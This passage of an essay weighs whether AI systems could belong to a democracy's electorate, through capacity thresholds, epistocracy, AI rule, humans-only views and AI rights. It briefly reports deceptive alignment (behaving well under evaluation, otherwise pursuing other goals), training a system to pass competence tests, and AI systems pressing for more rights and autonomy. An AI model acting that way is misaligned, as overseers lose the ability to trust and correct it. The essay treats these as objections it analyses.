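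The strictest reading of the all-subjected principle requires members to be able to recognise the law as legitimate. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg base this reading on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that every legal system claims legitimate authority. A state can make such a claim only to a being able to accept it. It can fence in a bull, for example, but the bull cannot regard the fence as legitimate or illegitimate.

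An anarchist who thinks that every state is illegitimate still meets the condition, because it concerns the ability to recognise authority. Some researchers try to build machines that sort rules into those to obey and those to ignore. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg reply that this would not be enough, because a machine could do it without believing that any of the rules were legitimate. Such a belief requires moral concepts, which go beyond the ability to act intentionally and responsibly. The two doubted in 2022 that AI would ever meet the condition, partly because a system that functions like a moral agent may not be one.

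Under this version of the principle, no one belongs to the demos without the capacity, and any legal person who has it and can comply with the law is a member. The morally intelligent machine meets the moral condition by definition. If a legislature made it a legal person, it would belong to the demos, even though it has no stake in the demos's decisions.

### Requiring both patiency and agency

Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg avoid this result by requiring members to be both patients and agents, because only agents can exercise control and only patients have an interest in freedom. Freedom here may mean autonomy or the absence of unchecked power over the ruled, but in either case the ruled must have interests that can be harmed.

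Agency is not a substitute for patiency here. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg reject the proposal to count only the interest in leading an autonomous life as too narrow. It is also too broad in one respect. They point out that it seems to admit a machine that could make and revise plans but had no interest in its own autonomy. The machine would qualify through an ability that matters in people only because of what usually accompanies it.

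Requiring that a being be both an agent and a patient improves on the accounts of Christiano and Raz's followers, who describe an agent and assume that it is also a patient. López-Guerra's account doesn't need this change, since a being that can be hurt by exclusion is already both. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg are cautious in adding agency. They conclude that if only agents can exercise control, inclusion "could be limited" to them, which allows a state to exclude a patient who cannot act but does not oblige it to.

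### Emma

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imaginary being that plausibly meets both requirements. Emma is a whole-brain emulation, a computer system that reproduces the causal structure of a human brain. A fictional company, OpenMind, builds her in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. After the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error, she thinks coherently, and her mental abilities match or exceed those of a normal adult. In the story, the science of consciousness strongly suggests that she has experiences like ours.

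OpenMind then trains Emma to be safe and useful. It erases her memories, deceives her about whether she has escaped and removes beliefs it dislikes. Bradley and Saad count disenfranchisement among ten ways this treatment plausibly wrongs her. Emma lives under legal, economic and political rules like everyone else, but she cannot vote, own property or make contracts of her own accord. The company also prevents her from developing political opinions, to avoid annoying customers. Bradley and Saad argue that her exclusion is wrong because she has a mind like an adult's, and so a similar interest in having a say over the arrangements that affect her.

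Bradley and Saad accept that an AI welfare officer may be necessary to look after Emma's interests, but call this "very far from sufficient". Anthropic was, to their knowledge, the first major developer to appoint one. Emma's life depends on laws and institutions outside OpenMind, where an officer inside the company has no power. The company also sells copies of her in many countries and cannot ensure that each country will represent her properly. Their objection would hold even if the officer were completely honest, because it concerns how little the officer could decide.

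A defender of any of the thresholds would have difficulty excluding Emma for lack of capacity if she were left to think for herself. She could use a ballot, judge laws and feel the insult of exclusion. But during training, when she begins to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief, and it makes her averse to reflecting on her own values. By the time she is on sale, she may not want a vote, and she may no longer be able to revise her ideas about justice, as Christiano's test requires, or to judge independently, as Mráz's requires.

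Excluding her on this basis would resemble keeping a group out of school and then denying its members the vote because they could not read. But giving her a vote while OpenMind still controlled her beliefs would give OpenMind a vote for every copy it sold. Whether the threshold excludes or includes her, the result cannot be fair until the company stops interfering with her mind. Supporters of the view could accept this if they added that nobody may gain from destroying the capacity another being needs in order to vote.

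Bradley and Saad acknowledge that someone might doubt whether Emma is conscious. They think it reasonable to put the probability that she is conscious and has moral interests at 50 per cent or more, and unreasonable to put the probability that her interests are at least comparable to a human's below 1 per cent. Emma resembles people in both her behaviour and the structure that produces it, so there is much better evidence that she has experiences than that a language model does. They also imagine Antony, a successor to today's language models, and argue that he would deserve moral consideration because there is a real chance that he is a moral patient. That chance is again a better reason to care for him than to give him a vote.

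### Having a right and using it

One objection to every version of the threshold is that the capacity needed to use a right is not a condition for having it. A woman under anaesthetic on election day cannot vote, but she still has the right to. If people can hold other rights they cannot exercise, as an infant who owns property does, it is not clear why the right to vote should be different.

Threshold theorists already hold that the political status of people above the threshold depends on having the capacity, not on exercising it, so an adult who never thinks about politics keeps her vote. One objection is that they should be equally generous to people below the threshold.

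Defenders of a minimum capacity can best reply that the reason for giving people votes does not apply to some people, and that they never meant to infer the lack of a right from the inability to use it. The woman under anaesthetic still has the moral capacity that grounds her right, while the infant does not have it yet. This reply works if votes exist to give equal authority to everyone who can judge justice. If votes exist to protect people from neglect by their rulers, the reason applies to the infant as much as to anyone, and a proxy might solve the practical problem of the infant's inability to vote. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on the purpose of voting, about which Saunders and the defenders of the interest view also disagree.

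Christiano's account is more vulnerable than this answer suggests, because it relies partly on people's interest in being publicly recognized as equals. Denying someone the vote may publicly mark her as an inferior member, whether or not she can judge what is just. Mráz examines this symbolic argument at length and finds it fairly weak. He accepts that a state must not insult its citizens, but thinks it might remove the insult by explaining their exclusion in the right way or by publicly showing them respect in another way.

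Mráz takes the argument from subjection to law more seriously. The law determines an infant's rights, including those she cannot exercise, so she is subject to it in a way that matters even if she cannot recognise its authority. He concludes that this is a real reason to include people below the threshold, though other reasons may outweigh it, such as the danger that someone else will control their votes. His argument applies to children and adults with severe mental disabilities because they already hold rights under the law. It would apply to an experiential machine only if a legislature had first given it rights of its own.

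## The view that more competent voters should have more power

Under a capacity threshold, a professor of economics and a man who has never read a party programme each get one vote. Dahl feared that once competence became a condition for voting, people would want to go further, and some philosophers do. They hold that people with better political judgment should have more power, and they call such a system epistocracy.

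Epistocracy and a capacity threshold can both test voters, but they differ in whom they exclude. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) calls all modern democracies weakly epistocratic because they exclude children as incompetent. He proposes an exam for voters, and everyone who passed would still have an equal vote. According to Munn, in *Against Democracy Epistocracy*, democracies now require roughly that a voter understand the nature and significance of voting and be able to choose between options. Nearly every adult meets this standard, but Brennan would take the vote from many of them because he considers their political competence too low.

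Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, describes four forms that an epistocracy could take:

- An exam, with votes only for those who pass.
- Plural voting, which gives everyone a vote and gives competent people extra ones.
- A council, open to anyone who passes a test, that can strike down laws but cannot make them.
- A "simulated oracle", in which everyone takes a test, and those who pass vote for themselves and for the people in their own demographic group who failed.

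The simulated oracle is a kind of proxy voting, except that the people represented are adults who could have cast their own ballots.

### Mill's extra votes

John Stuart Mill made the best-known case for plural voting in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wanted most adults, women included, to have a vote, because he thought it degrading for people to have their fate decided without being consulted and because he thought taking part in politics educates people. But he denied that everyone is entitled to an equal voice. When two people must decide something that concerns them both, Mill thought the wiser person's opinion should count for more. He suggested extra votes for graduates and for people whose occupations demand judgment, with an exam through which poor people could earn them too. He wanted to limit the extra votes so that the educated could not outvote everyone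 else and govern in their own favour.

Under Mill's scheme, a person gets a basic vote because others have power over his life and because voting improves him. Good judgment earns him extra votes on top of that one. The morally intelligent machine, which reasons well but has no interests, might deserve the extra votes on Mill's reasoning without having any claim to the basic one.

### Brennan's competence principle

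Brennan starts by imagining three juries in criminal trials. The first ignores the evidence and convicts, the second convicts because of wishful thinking and conspiracy theories, and the third convicts because the defendant is a Muslim. Brennan argues that the defendant has no duty to accept any of these verdicts, and that a government that knowingly enforced one would act unjustly. He explains this by the competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take away citizens' life, liberty or property by force, or to significantly alter their prospects, through a decision made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body, or made in an incompetent or unreasonable way.

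The principle concerns how people reach a decision, not whether the decision is correct. Brennan imagines a physician who asks a witchdoctor for advice and prescribes whatever drug the letters in some alphabet soup spell. She wrongs her patient even if it is the right drug. Likewise, a defendant whom a jury convicts carelessly does not have to accept the verdict just because the jury decided every other case carefully.

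Brennan extends the principle to elections in several steps:

1. Government decisions resemble verdicts. The state imposes them by force, so citizens cannot walk away, and the stakes are high, since bad monetary policy can turn a recession into a depression.
2. Citizens therefore have a right to competent officials, as defendants have a right to competent juries.
3. Voters choose the officials, so voters also hold power over other people, including children and resident foreigners who have no vote.
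4. An electorate that chooses at random, from wishful thinking or out of racism exposes all these people to undue risk.
5. Unconditional universal suffrage allows such an electorate to decide, so it is unjust.

These steps depend on Brennan's claim that a vote is a form of power over other people. He accepts that people have a basic right to govern themselves, but he thinks nobody has a basic right to govern others. In his view, each voter ought to be able to justify their very small share of that power.

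The argument's most doubtful step is the move from the electorate to the individual voter, and Mráz finds the same gap in arguments for a threshold. Brennan replies that the right to vote is a kind of authority even when one ballot changes nothing. He adds that a jury loses its authority if some members turn out to be racists, however reasonable the others are. But a few careless voters among millions are far less likely to change an election than a few racist jurors are to change a verdict.

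Brennan does not claim that his exam would be perfectly just. He compares it to the voting age, which wrongs some competent young people, but less than an incompetent jury wrongs a defendant. Munn objects that because democracies already have a voting age, the universal suffrage Brennan condemns is also a restricted franchise. Munn also complains that Brennan never says how much competence a voter needs. The people who failed the exam would have their lives, liberty and property in the hands of a government they had no part in choosing, which is close to the harm the exam is supposed to prevent. Everyone would be in that position if an AI system ruled.

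### If a machine judged better than anyone

The competence principle sets a minimum, so citizens would not become incompetent merely because a better judge appeared. Jurors, for example, do not have to be the best available judges of evidence. But the principle rests on the idea of undue risk, and whether a risk is undue depends partly on the alternatives. Setting bones by touch was acceptable before there were X-rays but would be negligent today. If reliable AI judgment about policy were cheap and available, voters who ignored it might be negligent too, and the standard could rise until no one could meet it without AI help.

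Brennan's argument would then disqualify everybody without establishing who should rule instead. To justify rule by AI, its supporters would also need a claim about results, such as Brennan's claim that a restricted electorate would probably produce more just outcomes. An essay from the research group Forethought argues for eventually handing decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral questions, because they are more likely to be right. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes rule by a superintelligent system as the epistocratic argument "carried to its logical extreme".

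The philosopher Sean Donahue defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (2025), he argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to it. How far he is right depends on the kind of objection. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates instrumental objections, which predict bad results, from non-instrumental ones, which hold that an arrangement is wrong whatever its results. Donahue's definition assumes that the AI gets better results, which rules out most instrumental objections. Those objections apply again when someone proposes a particular AI system, because it might not get better results.

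### Experts and bosses

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political questions have correct answers and that some citizens know more of those answers than others. He denies that knowing more gives anyone authority, and he calls the view that it does the expert/boss fallacy. Dahl uses his example of the doctor and the patient to make the same point.

Brennan replies that he never says experts should be bosses, only that incompetent people should not be. This is a fair defence of his exam, since the people who pass it would have had votes anyway. It does not help supporters of AI rule, who would have to justify giving political power to a machine that has none now, so Estlund's objection is harder for them to answer.

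One possible justification comes from Raz's account, on which an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Rost points out that citizens would then need only to check the machine's record, not to understand its reasoning. But checking would become harder the further the machine's abilities exceeded theirs. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some systems have proved reliable enough to count as "Artificial Epistemic Authorities", whose outputs may deserve more trust than the judgment of human experts. That is a reason to believe such a system's conclusions about a policy, but a citizen can believe that a policy is best and still deny that the system may impose it.

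Estlund also holds that any basis for distributing political power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view, roughly those of reasonable people. An exam does not meet this requirement because reasonable people disagree about where competence begins. Suppose one candidate would help the economy but damage civil liberties, and another would do the reverse. Someone who cares most about civil liberties could reasonably deny that a voter needs to know any economics. Another voter might know nothing about the candidates but rightly follow the advice of a clever sister, which an exam would not detect.

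Rule by AI would not involve dividing citizens into competent and incompetent, so it would not mark some as inferior to others. But justifying it would still require reasonable people to accept that the particular AI system judges best, including when it trades growth against liberty. Rost argues that if citizens could not follow the system's reasons at all, better institutional design would not solve the problem, because public justification assumes that rulers and ruled think in roughly similar ways.

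### Unmeasured bias

Estlund's demographic objection is that people who pass a test of competence may also have traits that make their judgment worse. On tests of political knowledge in the United States, women score lower on average than men, and black and Hispanic respondents lower than non-Hispanic white ones. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* attributes much of this to unequal access to schools, workplaces and politics. Brennan himself expects that people who passed his exam would be disproportionately white, well-off, educated, employed men. Estlund thinks such people could act in good faith and still have biases they do not notice. Choosing a demographically balanced set of graduates might not remove the problem, because the trait that distorts judgment could come with education itself.

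Epistocrats have two replies to the objection that epistocracy would harm the disadvantaged. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* concludes that the objection relies on questionable empirical assumptions and that some forms of epistocracy avoid it. *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* argues that the same reasoning counts against democracy, so it doesn't favor either system.

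A machine has no race, sex or class and would gain nothing by favouring one, so in that respect the objection fails against AI rule. But a machine could also have a defect that tests of its competence do not reveal, because some groups wrote far more of the text it learned from than others did, and because the people who build and test it come from a narrow section of society. Its blind spots would also matter more if a country took every decision on its advice, because every ministry would share them. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that large, varied groups can decide better than experts because experts tend to overlook the same things. Rost adds that Landemore's argument concerns groups of people who share a human way of thinking, so it is an open question whether such groups would also decide better than a machine that thinks differently.

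*On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem* (Gibbons 2022) discusses María Pía Méndez's related objection that a uniform group of well-informed rulers would not know what less informed citizens prefer. This objection seems much weaker against a machine, because a language model could interview every citizen at length. But citizens who no longer decided anything might stop forming the opinions the model needed to ask about.

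Human epistocrats would also have a reason to keep others ignorant. After the abolition of slavery in the United States, opponents of an educational qualification for voting warned that states could neglect to educate the freed people. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* extends the warning to any epistocracy, since those in power could keep their advantage by leaving unequal schooling as it was. A machine without interests would have no privilege to protect and so no such reason, but a company that owned it might.

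### Testing for good motives

Kogelmann argues that nobody could put epistocracy into practice because nobody could identify the competent voters. He divides political competence into five parts: reasoning well, knowing current events, knowing social science, knowing which policies are morally permissible, and being motivated to vote accordingly. The last two are needed because a very well-informed electorate could still vote for racial segregation. An exam can measure reasoning and factual knowledge, and perhaps moral reasoning, but not motivation, because people who lack it will lie.

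Kogelmann also considers allocating votes by a visible trait that tends to accompany good motives, such as volunteering. If volunteering earned votes, people who wanted power would volunteer to get it, and volunteering would stop being a sign of good motives. He also does not accept Brennan's claim that most voters already vote morally. Studies that Brennan relies on show that self-interest explains little about political attitudes, but some of them find that party loyalty or racial prejudice explains more.

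This argument still partly holds for AI systems. Testers can put an AI system through millions of invented decisions and rerun it under slightly different conditions, which no one can do with a voter. But a developer that wanted its system to qualify would train it to pass, and the test would lose its value just as volunteering did, probably much faster. Rost mentions that a model could be deceptively aligned, behaving well under evaluation and pursuing other goals once people are using it. Munn remarks that Brennan's exam would show at most that someone could vote competently, not that she does, and this is equally true of a test of an AI system.

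An epistocrat may say that even if the test is imperfect, an electorate with most of the required qualities is still better than one without them. Kogelmann responds by comparing two cars. One has five faults that could cause a fatal accident and the other has two, but the second is more dangerous if its faults occur more often. Similarly, a machine that never made factual mistakes would be a worse ruler than an ignorant electorate if the machine's values were badly wrong.

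### Competence and trustworthiness

In *Against Epistocracy*, Moraro (2018) objects that Brennan mistakes voters' competence for their trustworthiness. A financial adviser may understand the market perfectly and still recommend whichever fund pays her the largest commission. Her clients need to know whose interests she serves, which they cannot learn from her skill. Of the standard objections, this one seems to lose the least force when the more competent judge is an AI system, because greater skill makes an untrustworthy ruler more dangerous.

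Moraro also worries that human epistocrats would vote more selfishly than a larger electorate. He thinks people vote unselfishly partly because they lose nothing by doing so when theirs is one ballot among many. Kogelmann replies that in experiments some otherwise selfish people voted morally even when they had a one-in-eleven chance of deciding the result, and no epistocracy would be that small. This dispute does not matter for a machine with no interests of its own. What matters instead is who decides what the machine will pursue, and for current systems that is the developer. If the developer's experts alone set its values, giving the machine more power would also create an epistocracy of engineers.

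Moraro also objects that bad voting does not affect all citizens equally, and that Brennan's argument supports paternalism. Both objections are stronger when the ruler is an AI system. Bad decisions would not affect a system that had no interests, and a system that knew better than people what was good for them would be especially well qualified to act paternalistically.

Dahl's worry that guardians would abuse their power may apply only to human rulers, since a machine might be free of the ambition that corrupts people. Rost answers with the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that power is never used. Even a perfectly benevolent machine would dominate its citizens by this definition unless they could overrule it, and if they could do so reliably, they would still be ruling.

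### What a people achieves

Donahue does not think that AI rule is acceptable. He argues that his own objection applies to every form of epistocracy, because none gives a people, as distinct from its individual members, enough opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement. For example, when a country abolishes the death penalty after decades of argument, abolition becomes part of its history as something its people did. If a machine had ordered it, the law would be just as good and the executions would have stopped sooner, but abolition would not be the people's achievement.

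This objection does not depend on the machine making mistakes, so it still applies under Donahue's generous definition of AI epistocracy. Its weakness is that some people suffer for the achievement. Prisoners executed during those decades of argument gained nothing from their country's moral growth, and they could fairly ask why they should have died for it. The objection is more convincing when the machine's advantage is small or the stakes are modest. It also seems less damaging to Mill's plural voting than to AI rule, since under Mill's scheme most people still vote and could claim some part in what the country did.

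### Advice, rule and membership

A political system could keep most of the benefit of a better judge without giving that judge power. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) proposes that citizens use AI-generated collective judgments to understand themselves and one another, and warns that making those judgments binding would be "profoundly disempowering". Using the judgments only as advice avoids the expert/boss fallacy and leaves the people to make their own decisions. It does not fully answer Moraro, because voters who follow an adviser they cannot check still give up much of their power.

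The epistocratic argument supports such advice, and perhaps AI rule, far more directly than it supports admitting AI systems to the demos. Lebrun's *The Artificial Voter* asks under what conditions AI should have voting power and whether it could satisfy the usual justifications for voting rights better than human voters. For example, AI might process more information, avoid some cognitive biases and represent underrepresented people, including future generations. These are all benefits to other people, so they give no reason to think that the system would lose anything by being left out.

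Giving an AI system a vote is also not a sensible way to obtain these benefits. One wise vote among ten million would almost never change a result. The system would need a very large block of votes to improve decisions by voting, and it would then be ruling. It could influence far more votes by explaining the issues to voters who wanted its help.

Brennan holds that nobody has a basic right to power over others. On his account, the vote is an instrument for producing competent government, and a state does not wrong a competent outsider by withholding it. An AI system that held a vote only because it judged well would therefore have no grounds for complaint if the state took the vote away when a better model came out.

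## The view that only humans should be members

The views discussed so far all set a condition that some machine could meet in principle. An AI system might turn out to have feelings, to be able to judge what is just, or to know more about politics than any voter. Some people think none of this would make it a member of a democracy, because only humans can belong to the demos. They give different reasons, which do not all exclude the same machines.

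### Belonging to the human kind

An adult with a very severe cognitive impairment may never meet a threshold of political capacity, yet hardly anyone thinks she belongs to her country less than her neighbours do. A common explanation is that human beings normally can reason about politics, and she shares in their standing because she is one of them. On this view, an AI system has no such standing, however well it reasons, because it is not human. The explanation is attractive because it includes every human being and no machine.

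The view that only humans should be members determines who is a member, but not who can vote. Infants are human, so a country that does not let them vote needs a further reason, such as a capacity threshold. An AI system could meet that threshold and still be excluded because it is not human.

This explanation relies on the capacity it is meant to set aside. If it matters that human beings normally reason, that is presumably because reasoning matters, and then a being that can reason seems to have a better claim to membership than one that only belongs to a kind whose members normally reason. The argument supports including the impaired adult, who might otherwise be left out, but it gives no reason to exclude Emma, the emulated human mind that Bradley and Saad imagine. It might even support including other machines, since language models are also a kind whose members can normally explain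 a ballot measure.

The philosopher Eva Kittay avoids this problem by denying that moral status depends only on a being's own capacities. Her paper *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005) replies to Jeff McMahan, who holds that psychological capacities give persons their special status and compares favouring one's own species to a virulent nationalism. Kittay thinks it is more like favouring one's own family. Parents do not protect a child because she meets some standard, and would not stop if they learned that she never would. *Full Rights Dilemma* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) cites Kittay to support the idea that a being could have high moral status without the usual abilities of an agent. Schwitzgebel is sympathetic to treating all human beings as full persons from birth.

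A father owes more to his daughter than to the girl next door, but the girl next door still has rights. In the same way, Kittay's comparison of humanity to a family can explain why every human being should be a member, but it does not show that a machine with similar interests should be excluded. This weakness matters less for voting than for moral status, because states already favour their own members, and few people think a country insults foreigners by not letting them vote. But a foreigner can often move to the country and become a citizen, while an AI system could never become human, even if it had spent its whole existence under the country's laws.

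Emad Mostaque, a founder of Stability AI, appeals to origins instead. In *Personhood in the Intelligence Age* (2026), he calls personhood "a standing, not a score". A newborn has it before she can do anything, and the dying do not lose it, so he thinks it depends on what kind of beginning a being had and whether it belongs to a line that a community protects as its own. No improvement in a machine's abilities could change its beginning. But it is unclear what Mostaque's test implies about Emma, whose makers built her mind from the brains of human volunteers.

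Others give a religious reason. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, writes that American law historically reserved rights such as free speech for human beings because of beliefs about their created nature. If many citizens do not share those beliefs, the state needs a reason that they could also accept, as Estlund requires of any basis for distributing political power. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that there is one. In *Who Has Rights?*, he says that the view that only humans matter "sounds like self-dealing", and asks how anyone could defend it without simply insisting on it. His challenge concerns beings that can suffer, and he agrees that a machine with no more inner life than a rock does not matter morally.

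The appeal to kind explains an apparent inconsistency in American law. The essay *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that the states that have denied personhood to AI have also declared embryos to be persons. If an embryo is a person because of what it may become, an AI system that may come to share human characteristics has a similar claim to personhood. The two policies are consistent only if personhood depends on being human.

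Rawls's account of the person rules out this appeal. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, use his two moral powers, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, instead of the usual question of whether AI is sentient. On this approach, it does not matter what a being is made of or how it began. The blog post *Different Strokes for Different Folks...er, Persons* describes a paper that rejects any attempt to redefine sentience so that AI systems could never qualify, regarding this as rigging the game. The paper holds that today's systems lack the relevant capacities and that future ones will not acquire them by accident. It also sees a difficulty in giving a machine with these capacities exactly the same rights as people, because the machine could split into identical copies and merge again.

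### Democracy as human self-government

Another argument is that democracy is how human beings govern themselves, so a machine's vote would defeat the purpose of an election even if it were the wisest vote cast. This argument involves no claim about the moral status of machines. Similarly, a travel agent may know better than anyone in a family which resort they would enjoy, but if she had a vote on where they went, the choice would no longer be simply the family's own.

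Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali defend a related position in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024). Researchers have tried using language models to summarise and combine citizens' opinions and to predict how people would vote. Lazar and Manuali think that parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, so automating them can destroy that value even when the results are good. For example, if a model correctly predicted a citizen's choice and cast her ballot without consulting her, the count would be the same but she would not have decided anything. They also think that people who disagree deeply need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile their interests. They would keep language models out of formal decisions but let them help citizens find information and hold their leaders to account.

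This is a convincing reason not to let machines stand in for human voters. It does not directly apply to a machine that votes on its own behalf, because that machine's ballot replaces nobody's decision. Using the argument to exclude such a machine requires assuming that only humans belong to the group that governs itself, which is the question in dispute. Similarly, a Victorian politician could have said that Parliament was how men governed themselves and that a woman's vote would defeat its purpose. He would have been wrong, because women lived under the same laws and had as much to lose from them.

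*Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who felt that denying rights to AI was uncomfortably similar to slave owners denying rights to slaves, but ultimately rejected the comparison. The comparison fails for a machine that feels nothing, because such a machine cannot be harmed as slaves were.

Defenders of human self-government can reply that women already shared the life that politics regulates. Voters grow old, fall ill, raise children and sometimes go to war, and they have to live with what they choose. A machine with none of these concerns would be voting on other people's lives. This is a good reason to exclude the morally intelligent machine, but only because that machine has no stake in the result. Emma does have a stake, because bad laws could make her miserable, even if her life is unlike that of any human citizen.

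The argument may also depend on how many machines vote. Donahue worries that a people could not regard laws made by a machine as its own moral achievement. The laws would still be largely the people's own work if a thousand machines voted alongside ten million people, but not if a hundred million machines did.

### Control and accountability

The argument from risk also depends on how many AI systems could vote, because a company could gain votes by copying its system even if each copy decided for itself how to vote.

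Political rights could also make AI systems harder to supervise. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, warns that such rights might forbid intrusive monitoring or tests that deceive a system into believing an invented situation is real. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, writes in the newspaper Mint that giving rights to a system far more intelligent than people would be "a recipe for disaster", because it would compete with them for computing power and demand more autonomy. Suleyman has a commercial interest in the question, since Microsoft sells AI systems and a system with rights would be harder to sell.

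Rights for machines might also shield the people who own them. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), by Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, argues that machines are not the kind of thing that can have rights. In their legal argument, they compare robot rights with corporate rights, which they think have mainly given capital more power over politics at the expense of workers, consumers and voters.

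Accountability seems a better reason to refuse machines other rights than to refuse them the vote, because human voters do not have to answer to anyone for their choices, and the secret ballot ensures that they cannot be made to. A machine with a vote would instead let its owner escape the limit of one vote per person.

Salib and Goldstein write in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people would be safer if AI systems had the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that humans and AI systems would gain far more from trading with each other than from fighting, just as trade between countries tends to promote peace.

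Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, address the fear that a machine with rights could never be switched off. They argue that American law could recognise a future AI system as a natural person and still permit its suspension, if the suspension was reversible and preserved the system's state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. They take no position on whether anyone should build such a system.

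Neither proposal gives AI systems a vote. If they could vote, anyone able to suspend them shortly before an election could change the result. A court could review each suspension, but even a suspension made honestly for safety reasons would affect the balance between parties if the suspended systems tended to vote alike.

The argument from risk is an external justification in Mráz's sense, so it is compatible with a machine having a claim to vote. It would no longer hold if someone found a way to limit copying and keep AI systems under control. It therefore supports excluding AI systems for now, but not permanently.

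### Hoel and Aguirre

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, November 2026), a working paper, combines a claim about consciousness with a claim about loss of control. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. They distinguish two kinds of legal person. A natural person has rights because she inherently deserves them. A juristic person, such as a company, has some of the same rights because this is convenient. They trace the second idea to Pope Innocent IV, who wrote in 1250 that a monastery could hold rights, but not the same kind as a human being, because it had no soul.

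They think natural personhood requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes good and bad experiences. They argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, and that if these systems were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind to make them persons. One difficulty is that frontier systems increasingly work as swarms, which makes it hard to find a single lasting subject who could hold the rights.

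This is not strictly a humans-only view. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, a summary of the paper, Hoel (2026) says it would be wrong to rule out AI personhood merely because a system runs on silicon. A future system could qualify, and Emma might qualify too. The argument about today's systems also relies on theories of consciousness that scientists dispute.

Their claims about control would apply even to a conscious system. Hoel argues that rights are by nature freedoms from control, so giving them to AI systems means losing control of those systems. He adds that if AI systems could vote, they could copy themselves and would soon outvote all humans. He also expects some AI systems to use almost any right to press for more rights.

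Hoel and Aguirre are especially worried about a proposal in Delaware for a company that an AI agent would run alone. American companies can spend money to influence elections, so an agent running one could affect an election without having a vote. They recommend keeping AI systems under the control of natural persons, registering the systems, and requiring that courts be able to read the reasons for the systems' decisions.

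The claim about copying is more convincing because it depends only on each copy getting a vote. It is less certain that small rights would lead to large ones. Companies have owned property and made contracts for centuries without acquiring the right to vote in public elections. Hoel replies that people find it easier to see an AI system as human than a company, and that AI systems can argue for their own rights. But companies have had very good lawyers to argue for their rights.

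The two claims could conflict. If a system were dangerous but had the right kind of consciousness, the first would support giving it rights and the second would oppose it. Hoel and Aguirre hope to prevent this by building "qualiaphobic" AI, systems designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. *Anima, Bicameral*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, questions whether anyone knows how to do this. Removing the internal features that resemble human consciousness might not make a system unconscious, and could damage its multi-step reasoning. If the plan did work, every capable machine would be morally intelligent, and excluding it would not wrong anyone.

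### The American statutes

Some American states have written a humans-only rule into law. *Denying Personhood to AI* (May 2026), by Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander, documents bills from twelve states that deny legal personhood to AI, declare it non-conscious, or include related provisions. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), an AI Frontiers commentary by Alexander and Caviola, reports that four such bills had become law by September 2026. Idaho enacted its ban in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee has since followed.

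AI was a minor concern in the early bills. Idaho's bill also denied personhood to animals, inanimate objects and environmental entities. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later, a state representative introduced a bill that listed AI alongside atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and weather as things that could never have legal status. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri use the same list of eleven categories, with definitions copied from Utah's law.

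Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin deal with AI directly. They would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or holding corporate office. None had become law by September 2026. Ohio's definition of AI, quoted in the post *Ohio House Bill 469*, covers any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, so it would cover Emma. The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, says that a talking donkey would still not be human. According to the newsletter *What is a person?*, he also wants to stop people from blaming AI systems for what they did themselves.

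None of the provisions that Alexander and Caviola describe mentions voting. The four enacted laws rule it out indirectly by broadly preventing AI systems from holding rights. They changed little in practice, since AI systems had no rights before. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood.

Legal personhood would not automatically give AI systems the vote. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, distinguishes a thin form of personhood without the vote from a thick form that includes it. A state can therefore keep AI systems out of its elections without deciding whether they may ever own property or be liable for damage.

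Alexander and Caviola argue that the broad bans are premature. Scientists disagree about whether AI could be conscious, and a legislature cannot settle the question by declaring that AI is not conscious. Legal status might make it easier to hold an autonomous system responsible for harm, since a court could fine it or cut off its access to computing power. They accept that copying is a danger, but suggest that a law banning only AI voting would deal with it better. They speculate that voting might teach AI agents human norms of civic duty, but offer no evidence for this.

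Their case for a narrow law is persuasive, but their worry that bans are hard to reverse matters less for voting than for other rights. A legislature that banned AI voting could repeal the ban later. If it gave votes to millions of AI systems and regretted it, those systems could vote against any attempt to take away their right to vote.

The public may not want to give AI systems votes. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median forecast was that 30 per cent of citizens would support civil rights for such systems ten years after the first one existed. The sample probably overrepresented people who consider digital minds likely or important, and Caviola and Saad advise caution about all the numbers.

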